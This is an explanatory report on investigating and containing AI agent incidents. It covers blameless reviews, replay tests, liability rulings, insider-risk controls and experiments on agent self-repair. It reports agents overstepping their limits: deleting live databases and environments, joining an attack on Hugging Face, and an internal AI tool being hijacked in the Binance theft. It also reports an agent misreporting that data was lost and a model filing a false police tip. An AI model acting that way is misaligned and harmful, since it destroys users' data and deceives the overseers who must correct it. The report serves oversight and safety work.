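A blameless review looks for the causes of an incident in the system and does not punish honest error. Reviewers establish what each person saw, knew and was trying to do, then ask why the harmful action seemed sensible at the time. Software companies use these reviews because the people closest to an accident know most about it and will hide what they know if they expect to lose their jobs. Amazon describes its process, Correction of Error, as a way to learn from any incident, whether or not customers noticed it.

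The idea owes much to the psychologist James Reason, whose 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* argues for a "just culture". Reason thought that punishing every error would stop people reporting errors, but that excusing everything would look unfair to careful colleagues. An organisation therefore needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct that its staff understand and trust.

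David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea into American hospitals, classifies errors by the choice a person made rather than by how much harm followed. The same categories can help with an agent, but the responses have to change.

| Conduct | Marx's response to a person | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error, such as a slip or a misreading | Console the person and fix the conditions | Fix the information, tools or permissions |
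| Risky conduct, such as a short cut that no longer seems dangerous | Coach the person and remove the reward for the short cut | Change the instructions or training that favour it |
| Recklessness, meaning conscious disregard of a serious and unjustified risk | Punish | Stop that use until retraining or tighter limits have changed the behaviour |

The bottom row has a real example. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, which in a person would look like recklessness. Knowing that they hadn't misunderstood was useful because it meant that a clearer warning would have done little good.

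Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, objects that the facts of an incident don't settle where error ends and recklessness begins. People draw that line afterwards, knowing how things turned out, so it matters a great deal who draws it. Dekker would rather begin by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. His objection applies strongly to companies that make the agents they use, such as Amazon, which is judging its own product when it decides whether the engineer or Kiro was at fault in an incident.

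The search for causes still applies when an agent makes the error, including asking why the action looked reasonable given the information available. A promise not to punish serves no purpose, because an agent has no job to lose and its explanations need checking anyway. Consolation and punishment don't apply either.

The people around the agent still need the protection. The engineer who turned off the approval requests may be the only person who knows why. Perhaps the agent was asking forty times an hour, or a manager wanted the work finished by Friday. If the engineer expects to be fired for "user error", the reviewers may never learn the reason. Near misses are even easier to hide, because a person who stops an agent just in time can choose not to report it.

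People can still be responsible under a blameless approach. A manager who gives an agent full access to a live database after two written warnings has consciously accepted a serious risk, and Marx's scheme would allow a sanction. It would treat an engineer who unknowingly used a misconfigured role very differently.

### Replaying the situation

To help judge whether someone deserves blame, Reason recommends a substitution test, which he took from the psychologist Neil Johnston. Reviewers ask whether someone else with similar training and experience would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the person is unfair and won't prevent a repeat, because the next person will face the same conditions.

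This test is a thought experiment when applied to people, because colleagues who judge the case already know how it ended, and nobody can put the original person back in the situation without the memory of it. The operator of an agent can actually run the test by restoring a copy of the situation, isolated from live systems, and starting a fresh copy of the agent that has no record of the accident.

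Suppose a company's database maintenance agent finds a failed update and deletes a live environment to start again. The company recreates the task in a test system and runs it 200 times, first with the same agent and then with a comparable one from another supplier. It then repeats all the runs, adding only a clear label that marks the environment as live.

| Situation | Deletions by the agent that erred | Deletions by the other agent |
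|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 50 of 200 | 46 of 200 |
| With a label saying "live" | 4 of 200 | 3 of 200 |

The original agent deletes the environment in 25% of runs, and given the sample size, the true rate is between roughly 19% and 31%, so the accident was not a freak event. The other agent deletes it at almost the same rate, so switching supplier would hardly help here. The label makes far more difference than the choice of agent. If the other agent had deleted the environment in only 2 of its 200 unlabelled runs, the company would have good reason to suspect the original model or the software around it.

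These percentages apply only once the agent is in that situation. If the situation arises once in 2,000 tasks, a 25% chance of deletion means one deletion in 8,000 tasks, or one every 16 days at 500 tasks a day. With the label, the chance falls to 2%, and the company should expect a deletion every 200 days.

Finding no deletions in 200 runs would be harder to interpret. The replay may have left out whatever caused the accident, or the deletion may be too rare to show up in 200 runs.

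The operator also has to choose where the replay starts. An agent replayed from the beginning of the task may never reach the dangerous point, while one replayed from just before the deletion inherits every earlier mistake and makes only the last decision. Running both would show whether the error began early, with a wrong belief about the environment, or at the final step.

Amazon could test its argument by giving the December task, with the same role and approval settings, to Kiro, other agents and engineers who don't know the case. The human sample would be small because engineers are expensive and quickly learn what the test is about. Even so, if Kiro deleted the environment in 50 of 200 runs and none of 30 engineers did, "any developer tool or manual action" would be a poor description of the cause. Amazon has said it saw no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it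 hasn't published a comparison.

Several things can spoil a replay. If the logs are missing, the company has to guess what the agent saw. If the developer has updated or withdrawn the model, the replay tests its successor, which helps predict the next accident but is less useful for explaining the last one. The context may also have changed, for instance if someone has corrected the wiki page the agent read. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

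An action can pass the substitution test and still be unacceptable. If every agent on the market deletes the environment in a quarter of runs, no agent should have permission to delete it yet.

### The records a review needs

A replay measures how often an agent errs, but investigators also need to know where to look for the causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace accidents from an individual's mistake back to the organisation. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

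System factors are part of the agent wherever it runs: its training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to a job, such as a vague task, a misleading web page or more access than the work requires. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The researchers use "cognitive" only as a label for visible behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

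These causes usually work together. In the December outage, a contextual factor was the role's overly broad permissions. A system factor may have been an instruction or a training reward that favoured starting afresh over a small repair. The cognitive error could have been a failure to recognise that customers were using the environment, or a decision to delete it regardless. Better labelling would address only the first of these errors. Without Kiro's logs, nobody outside Amazon can tell which error occurred.

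Ezell and colleagues ask for three sets of records:

- **Activity logs.** These cover the standing instructions, the user's requests, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the time of each step. They should include the inputs and outputs of the scaffolding as well as those of the model.
- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, a log of recent changes, and settings such as the one that controls randomness. For severe incidents, they may need access to the model itself.
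- **Tool information.** This covers each tool's version and permissions, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the incident.

The change log matters because even a developer may not know why a model's behaviour has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have caused the problem.

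The agent's written reasoning is among the most useful records because it is relevant to all three kinds of cause. It can reveal a false assumption, such as "this is the test environment". Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its decision, but investigators can check whether the assumption mattered by changing that one fact in a replay.

Many operators will find that the records are gone. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If an operator discovers an agent's mistaken deletion six weeks later, the supplier could have no log of it. The researchers suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when something goes wrong, and making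 it longer from the start where agents handle money or other high-stakes work. Because logs contain private information, the researchers would put redacted versions in incident reports and give investigators the rest on request.

Public catalogues can't fill the gap. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor built from news reports. According to its AI-generated summary, poorly reviewed AI-generated code caused outages in both the online store and AWS, but Amazon says that none of the retail incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. The entry contains no logs, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a catalogue that requires information about the agent's mechanism, which the OECD's monitor and two similar collections don't explicitly record. *Open Problems in AI Incident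 Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent", and adds that collecting reports doesn't in itself reduce risk.

### What courts have decided

Courts decide who has to pay for an error, a question that a review of its causes does not settle. The best-known case involves an airline's chatbot that gave information but took no actions. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

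In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

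Air Canada lost on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove more than that the chatbot was wrong. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that reasonable reliance on the information had caused a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

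Records mattered here as well. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it didn't produce, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure, inferring that the airline would have produced a different one if it had one. Ezell and colleagues worry that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents, but this case shows that a company can also lose because it lacks evidence.

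A regional court in Munich has since gone further. It ruled on May 28, 2026 that the AI-written summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content, so Google couldn't rely on the legal protection for search engines and hosts (LG München I, 2026). A summary had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams, and the court granted an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The court rejected this, much as the Canadian tribunal had. Google said it would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

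A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that the campus existed, and promised to pay compensation if it was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the user, surnamed Liang, sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, and the judgment is final. The court found that an AI can't make a legally binding promise by itself and that the developer hadn't authorised the chatbot to make one. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the court's approach as based on fault.

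Under all three decisions, the AI has no legal responsibility of its own. They differ on when a company must answer for its AI, partly because the claims differed. Air Canada's customer relied on careless information about the airline's own fares, whereas Liang wanted to enforce a promise the company had never made. None of the cases involved an agent that deleted data or moved money.

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the text reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute therefore doesn't settle how to divide blame among the people and companies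 involved. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described the question of who is liable to consumers as "wide open".

### Dividing responsibility

One workable way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have changed. For the refund agent, the developer trained the model, a deployer built it into a product with tools and default settings, the airline operates that product, and a supervisor approves the larger payments.

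| Party | What it controls | When it should answer for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, updates and warnings about known weaknesses | The tendency appears in many products, or an update introduced it |
| Deployer | Tools, default permissions and approval screens | The product's design made the harm likely or hard to prevent |
| Operator | The agent's job, its access, and the means of recovery | It gave the agent more access than the job needed, or had no way to undo errors |
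| Approving employee | Whether a particular action goes ahead | The employee had the information, time and authority to refuse, and ignored a clear danger |

The passenger shouldn't have to work through this table. The airline chose the agent and took the fare, so it should repay the passenger and then seek a contribution from its suppliers if they were at fault. Replays can support that claim by showing whether the model misreads the same fare class in several companies' products, which points to the developer, or only with one deployer's software, which points to the deployer.

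In the December outage, Amazon was both deployer and operator, so no outside customer or supplier had a reason to demand the logs. If the operator and supplier were separate companies, each would want evidence that the other was at fault. An outside investigator is therefore more useful when one company fills both roles.

The employee who gives approval is the most likely to end up in Elish's crumple zone. Suppose the supervisor has to approve 300 payments a day. At 90 seconds each, that takes seven and a half hours, which leaves no time to make a phone call or look into a doubtful case. If the supervisor approves a payment to the wrong person, the log will show a human decision, and the airline may call it human error.

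The substitution test also works for the supervisor. The airline could mix the bad request into an ordinary day's approvals and give them to 20 other supervisors who haven't heard about the case. If only two approve it, the airline should talk to the original supervisor about the approval. If 17 do, the airline should reduce the number of requests or show the payee's name beside the name on the booking.

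## Treating an agent as a careless insider

An airline supervisor who approves a payment to the wrong person seldom loses their job. The airline explains the mistake, perhaps lowers the amount the supervisor can approve alone, and checks their work for a while. Security teams handle such cases through insider-risk management, which deals with the harm that trusted people do on purpose or by accident. If it also suits agents, operators may be able to use its methods instead of those built for intruders, without developing new ones.

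Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues for this approach in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published on October 10, 2026. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

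### Nadella's argument

Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular path through the code, but nobody can yet trace a model's action to particular training data or weights in the same way. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella argues that a supplier's assurances don't relieve those companies of responsibility.

He treats models as insiders because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He doesn't assume that models are malicious. Companies have spent decades learning to manage human insiders. They give each person an identity, limit what that person can do, log their actions, and set boundaries that contain the damage.

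Nadella's most important demand is that the controls sit outside the model. He takes this from a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Suppose the airline tells its refund agent never to pay more than $500. The agent has to read that rule, remember it and apply it correctly every time. If the payment system instead rejects anything above $500, the limit holds whatever the agent does. PocketOS had given its agent written rules, and the agent deleted the database anyway.

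Nadella sets out seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read.
- Companies should continuously test the whole system, including its response to failures, attacks and changes.
- Each company should set its own limits on a model's access and actions.
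- Auditors should be able to check a system without relying on the model that runs it.
- An authorised person should always be able to pause or stop a model mid-task.
- After a failure, companies should promptly tell the people affected and share what went wrong with the industry.

Microsoft's advice is good, though the company sells security software and access to other companies' models and would gain if its customers followed it. Tighter limits would have helped at PocketOS, and independent evidence would have helped Jason Lemkin, whose agent wrongly told him his data was gone.

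Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, distinguishes between what someone is capable of and what they have authority to do. A company keeps a register of who has signing rights on the treasury account, and an analyst doesn't get those rights just for being brilliant. Neely argues that when most companies deploy an agent, they settle both its capabilities and its authority with a single click, and keep no such register.

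Nadella's principles cover how to limit, watch and stop a model, but not how a company should decide whether to let it work again after an error.

### Three kinds of insider

The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has worked on insider threats since 2001, according to the institute's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022). A malicious insider intends harm, like an engineer who copies customer files to sell them. A careless insider might accidentally email the same files to the wrong address. A compromised insider is someone whose account or computer is controlled by an attacker, perhaps because they opened a phishing message.

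CERT researchers use the term "unintentional insider threat" for people who do harm without meaning to. *Unintentional Insider Threat: Contributing Factors, Observables, and Mitigation Strategies* set out to define the problem, explain its causes and count cases, because few people had recognised it as a research subject. CERT's definition covers a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access. This person acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent, and so harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or systems, or substantially raises the chance of serious harm later.

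Much of this definition fits a delegated agent, which has authorised access and can make mistakes without malice. The clause about later harm also helps, because it covers mistakes that haven't hurt anyone yet. For example, whoever left PocketOS's token in an unrelated file met the definition before the agent found the token.

The definition is less helpful for telling mistakes from attacks. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance's *Categories of Insider Threats* puts accidental disclosures, phishing scams and lost records in the same category. This makes sense for people, since training can help both the employee who loses a laptop and the one who falls for a phishing message. With an agent, responders need to know whether it made an error or was compromised before they restart anything.

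The definition is also limited to harm to the organisation. The false police tip and the attack on Scott Shambaugh didn't damage the operator's information or systems, so an operator that applied the definition strictly would have recorded neither as an incident.

### Binance and the compromised insider

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account of how they did it.

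In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool containing malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. This was sound intrusion response, but it couldn't undo what the attackers had already learned about what he worked on and with whom.

They then targeted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a director of a non-existent company contacted him in September, and after several interviews he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP tokens within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

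Both engineers were unintentional insiders in CERT's sense, but the AI tool was a compromised insider because the attackers were directing it. Its record of good work offered no protection. An error rate measures how often a tool goes wrong under its operator's control, and here the attackers were choosing the most damaging use of it. Better instructions or a warning would not have addressed that.

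Revoking the tool's access was the right response, and Binance had nine days to do it between the misuse of the tool and the theft. Jer Crane had only nine seconds to save PocketOS's database. Revoking the tool's access alone might not have been enough, because the attackers already controlled the developers' systems. Responders would also have had to cancel the credentials on those systems.

After the theft, Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals and revoked an authorisation that the attackers had used, according to its *Security Incident Update*. Binance also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Going without an internal AI tool for a few weeks is a very small loss compared with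 a theft of this size.

Before Binance lets such a tool run again, it needs to know how the attackers controlled the tool. If they used it as the engineer would have, the company should limit what one engineer can do to colleagues' systems through it. If they planted instructions, the company also has to close the channel those instructions came through.

### Coaching, narrower access and supervision

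Employers usually respond to a careless insider with some mix of coaching, narrower access, closer supervision and a gradual return to full duties. Each has an equivalent for agents, but some of those equivalents work much better than others.

Coaching an agent means changing its instructions or sometimes retraining it. A coached clerk normally understands why a mistake mattered and avoids similar ones, but an agent may apply a new rule too narrowly, too broadly, or only most of the time. The airline can check for this by replaying the case the agent got wrong, with and without the new rule.

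A test of the new rule should also replay some requests that were handled correctly. Suppose the rule forbids refunds to anyone whose name differs from the passenger's. It would prevent some wrong payments, but it would also stop refunds to parents who bought their children's tickets.

The comparison works best for narrowing access. Managers hesitate to lower a clerk's limit because the clerk may resent it as a punishment. An airline can cut an AI agent's permissions in minutes and restore them as easily. For example, it could have the payment system send each refund only to the card that paid for the ticket. The agent could still misread the fare rules, but it could no longer send the money to a stranger.

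Limits designed for people depend on how slowly people work, so they can be too loose for agents. A clerk who handles 40 refunds a day, of up to $500 each, can pay out at most $20,000 a day. An agent with the same limit that handles a thousand requests a day can pay out $500,000 a day. The airline should also cap the agent's daily total.

A supervisor can either check the agent's work afterwards or approve it beforehand. A manager might check one in ten of a careless clerk's refunds. If the agent gets five refunds wrong a day, checking at the same rate will catch one error about every two days. This is enough to show whether the error rate is changing, but nine in ten errors still go through unseen. Payments that nobody could recover therefore need approval beforehand.

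A second model could do some of the checking. Nadella recommends using models to test each other, but he also warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another. Suppose both models share a blind spot that accounts for half the errors. If the second model misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, 55% of all errors get through. It would still catch 90% in a test that included only errors outside the blind spot.

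### Restoring access in stages

An employee who has made a serious mistake may go back to routine work first and regain other duties later. An operator can restore an agent's duties in much the same way. OpenAI did a version of this after the Hugging Face incident by deciding separately whether to restart each type of work. For a refund agent that has paid the wrong people, the stages might look like this.

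| Stage | What the agent can do | What the airline needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Nothing | Evidence that no attacker was involved, and a specific change to make |
| Rehearsal | Process past requests without access to payments | Good results on repeated runs, including the requests that went wrong |
| Supervised | Prepare live refunds for a person to approve | Few corrections, from reviewers who have time to check properly |
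| Limited | Pay 50 refunds a day alone, up to a set total | No serious errors for longer than errors usually take to surface |
| Full | Handle all requests, with any permanent limits in place | A return to rehearsal after a severe error or a model update |

The longer errors take to surface, the more money a bad repair can cost. Suppose the repaired agent pays the wrong person in one request out of a hundred, at an average cost of $400, and the passengers who are owed the money complain after a week. If the airline restarts the agent in full, it will process 7,000 requests in that week and lose about $28,000. At 50 requests a day, the airline will lose about $1,400, and there is still a 97% chance of at least one wrong payment that would reveal the problem.

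This stage can't show that a rare error is gone. If the agent pays the wrong person once in 10,000 requests, a week at 50 requests a day has only about a 3% chance of revealing the error. Staging protects the airline against a botched repair, but for rare and costly errors the airline still needs limits enforced outside the model, such as allowing refunds only to the original card.

The 50 requests should be a random sample, because an agent's performance on a week of easy cases mostly shows how it handles easy cases. A manager can reasonably start a returning clerk on easy cases, because the clerk's confidence and care will carry over to harder ones. With the agent, the airline can instead keep the risk down by limiting the amounts.

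Staged restoration also costs money, because while the agent handles 50 refunds a day, people have to handle the other 950. At five minutes each, that is about 79 hours of work a day, or ten full-time staff. If tests show that the agent misreads only one fare class, which makes up 2% of requests, the airline can hold back those 20 refunds a day and restore the rest much sooner. If a new limit in the payment system has made the error impossible, the airline has little reason to keep the agent off that work.

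### Where the comparison breaks down

After a formal warning, a clerk may check each payment twice for months. An agent has no career to protect and may not remember the incident, so changing its permissions is a safer way to prevent a repeat than recording the lesson in its notes.

Managers also think of a careless insider as an individual. Suppose an airline has 50 clerks who each handle 20 refunds a day, and one of them misreads a fare class that makes up 1% of requests. That clerk will get one refund wrong every five days. If the airline replaces the clerks with copies of one agent that misreads the same fare class, it will get ten wrong a day. Suspending only the copy that was caught would leave the others making the same mistake, so the airline has to stop every copy from doing that work. But a successful repair also reaches every copy, whereas a manager would have to coach 50 clerks.

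Nadella's principle of model diversity could limit this kind of damage. If the airline splits its refund requests evenly between two models, a fault in only one of them affects half the requests. But the airline then has to learn the faults of two models, with less evidence about each.

Model updates are a further difficulty. An employee's track record describes the person still doing the job, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The agent then keeps its name, account and permissions, even though its track record comes from the old model. An operator can often stay on one version, although suppliers eventually retire old ones. It should treat an update much as it would a new employee, and repeat the rehearsal before the new version can make payments. Nadella's call to test system changes would cover model updates, provided that the company knows when its supplier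 has made one.

### Too much suspicion or too much trust

In November 2025, Microsoft advised treating AI "as a teammate, not a threat". Eleven months later, its chief executive wanted companies to assume that every model is compromised. These positions are closer than they sound, because Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) also called for controls and warned that some agents may turn against the organisations they work in.

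Assuming compromise is a good rule for designing a system. Controls that would contain an attacker will usually contain a mistake too, so the operator doesn't have to predict which it will face. But the assumption is a poor way to explain an incident once the harm has stopped. If the airline's security team investigated each of five wrong refunds a day as a possible attack, it would spend most of its time looking for intruders when there were none. Staff might also stop reporting small errors to avoid the investigations, which a just culture is meant to prevent.

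The word "insider" can also encourage too much trust, because it suggests someone the company has interviewed, who has some common sense and would ask before doing anything drastic. A company that thinks of an agent this way may give it an employee's access, as Amazon's staff said their company did with its AI tools. It may also give the agent new responsibilities too readily. A clerk who has been careful with refunds will probably be careful with baggage claims, but an agent's good results on one task are much weaker evidence of how it will do on another.

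Trusting the agent too much is probably more dangerous than trusting it too little, because the mistake is harder to notice. Too little trust soon causes queues and complaints, and a manager can relax the controls, whereas too much looks like efficiency until something goes badly wrong. The airline can reasonably treat most of its agent's errors as it would a clerk's, but it should give the agent less access than a clerk would have for the same work.

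## Two experiments in containing and undoing agent errors

An airline that returns its refund agent to work in stages still relies on people to stop the agent, repair the damage and decide what to change. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how much of this work an agent can do itself. In the first, the agent has written rules for what counts as an incident and how to repair it. In the second, the agent drafts several repair plans, and software that reflects people's preferences picks one.

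### From an incident to a new rule

AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, is software that builds an incident response cycle into an agent's own work. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to organise a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The request is harmless, but the agent copies a system file that lists the computer's user accounts into an unprotected working folder.

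Each AIR rule has a trigger, a check and a remedy. Here, running code triggers the rule, so after that step AIR has the agent inspect its environment and judge whether "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". One has, so the agent follows the remedy by deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the original task, even if the folder is still disorganized.

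Finally, the agent writes a new rule based on the incident, in this case one that blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. From then on, AIR checks the agent's plan for each step against the rule before the agent can use a tool.

Xiao and colleagues call this last stage eradication, but unlike eradication in NIST's guidance, it removes nothing. The agent keeps its model, credentials and role, and is blocked from only one kind of action. This suits an operator who wants to keep using the agent, but the tendency that caused the error remains. The block also depends on a language model recognising that a plan falls under the rule, whereas a payment system that rejects refunds above $500 needs no such judgement.

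### How well AIR worked

Xiao and colleagues tested a coding agent, an agent controlling a simulated household robot and an agent operating a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing benchmarks. Only some tasks led to an incident, because the agents sometimes refused or failed to do anything harmful.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
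|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 | All 122 considered repairable | 535 |
| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

These are high success rates, but almost four in five coding incidents were of kinds the researchers didn't expect the agent to repair, such as posting sensitive files online. For those, AIR could only help prevent a repeat.

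The researchers also wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of each risk, so they knew what to look for. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent, 89% for the browser agent and 96% for the robot. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that could miss other dangerous objects. Others required impossible repairs, such as restoring a file that could not be recovered.

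Many of the incidents also differed from the one at PocketOS, where the agent deleted data that nobody had asked it to touch. The researchers often produced incidents by telling the agent to do something risky, such as opening a phishing email and following its instructions. AIR's detection rates may therefore be lower for mistakes that its rule-writers haven't anticipated.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%. At a thousand refund requests a day, that would be 35 false alarms, each of which would end a legitimate request and perhaps trigger an unnecessary repair.

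The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. After a harmful step, detection took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repair took another 11 to 26 seconds. AIR looks for harm only after a step is complete, so it would have detected the PocketOS deletion too late to stop it. But if an undo command had been available, the agent could have started restoring the data within seconds.

### Does one rule cover the next variant?

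Xiao and colleagues tested whether the new rules prevented further incidents by running the same sample of tasks three times and keeping the rules from each round. The coding agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0, the robot's from 67 to 5 to 2, and the browser agent's from 8 to 1 to 0. The coding agent needed only nine rules, so a typical rule must have covered several similar tasks.

But by the second round, the agents had already seen every task in the sample. The experiment also counted only incidents, so a rule broad enough to block most useful work would have scored just as well. A stronger test would be to derive a rule from one incident, then try it on ten new tasks that could cause the same harm and ten safe tasks that look similar.

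Rules about plans would probably have missed some of the deletions described earlier. The agents in the July and September cases planned only to compare database structures and to clear out a test folder, so a rule against plans to delete live data might not have stopped them. A check on the command's actual target would have been more likely to stop them, for example by blocking the comparison tool from using the live database's address.

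Even checks on commands can be too narrow. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, the developer's guard blocked a Git command that discards unsaved work, but missed the same command when it had an extra option in the middle. Stale documentation was even harder to prevent, because a new form of it appeared within one to nine days of each new check.

### What happens as rules pile up

The same developer's rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A clear-out cut them by about a third, but they soon began growing again. Such growth seems to be common. A study by Chakrabarti, cited in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, found that instruction files in 1,867 software projects grew by 226% on average over their lifetimes.

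File length alone may not do much harm. An experiment with 1,650 coding sessions, also cited there, found that neither file length nor conflicting instructions had a significant effect on how well agents followed instructions. Faulty rules are a clearer problem. The developer's guard blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. Another fix synchronised files in the background and caused conflicts while agents were working on them.

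Small error rates also add up. If each rule wrongly stops one safe task in 10,000 and the mistakes are independent, nine rules will stop about one of a thousand daily refund requests, and 200 rules will stop about 20.

*AgentGuard* (2026) proposes a sensible way to limit the number of rules. It merges two rules only if they cover the same decision under equivalent conditions and call for the same safe response, and it preserves any exceptions. Every rule must also give the agent a safe alternative so that the agent can continue its job.

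Old rules need testing too, because a newer model may no longer make the mistake. The developer replayed five past failures with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

With only three runs for each version, though, an agent that still makes the mistake 10% of the time has a 73% chance of avoiding it in all three and appearing fixed. That risk is acceptable when retiring a rule about punctuation, but a rule that protects a database should stay unless something stronger replaces it.

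### What people want from a repair

AIR's rules specify a remedy in advance, but when nobody has foreseen the harm, the agent has to choose among possible repairs. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which repairs people prefer and used the results to guide an agent.

A language model wrote 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with plans for repairing it. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From these explanations, the researchers identified eight qualities of a plan:

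- how thoroughly it addresses the harm
- how closely it focuses on the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly the agent can carry it out
- how well it prevents a repeat
- whether it avoids causing new harm
- how well it informs the people affected
- how far it respects the user's choices

The researchers then collected judgements on 1,130 pairs of plans from 230 people, who scored each plan on these qualities and chose the one they would want if the harm had happened to them. With the other scores equal, an extra point out of five for speed or focus raised the odds of choosing a plan by almost 30%, while an extra point for thoroughness lowered them by about 27%. The other five qualities had no clear effect overall. Some qualities mattered more in certain settings, such as respect for the user's choices in mental health support and speed in managing city traffic.

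Raters who judged the same pair often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though careless rating could produce the same figure. The eight qualities also leave out preserving evidence, which helped to link OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. A fast repair can easily destroy evidence, so an operator should copy the logs somewhere safe before the agent changes anything.

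### Testing the preferred repairs

Li and colleagues then built a benchmark, BackBench, with 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel. It deletes the message, checks who has access to the file, shares the file in the correct private channel and explains the mistake. Each situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50.

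The baseline was Claude Sonnet 4.5 working without a selected plan. In the two guided versions, Claude drafted ten plans and carried out the best. One version chose the plan by having GPT-4.1 compare all ten against a written description of the eight qualities, and the other used a small model trained on the 1,130 judgements.

Thirty people watched pairs of recorded repair attempts and chose the better one in each pair. From their choices, the researchers estimate that, compared with the baseline, people would prefer the trained model's version 67% of the time and the written description's version 61% of the time. The advantage was clearest with the 15-step limit. The two guided versions were too close to rank with confidence, and an AI judge ranked them in the opposite order from the human raters.

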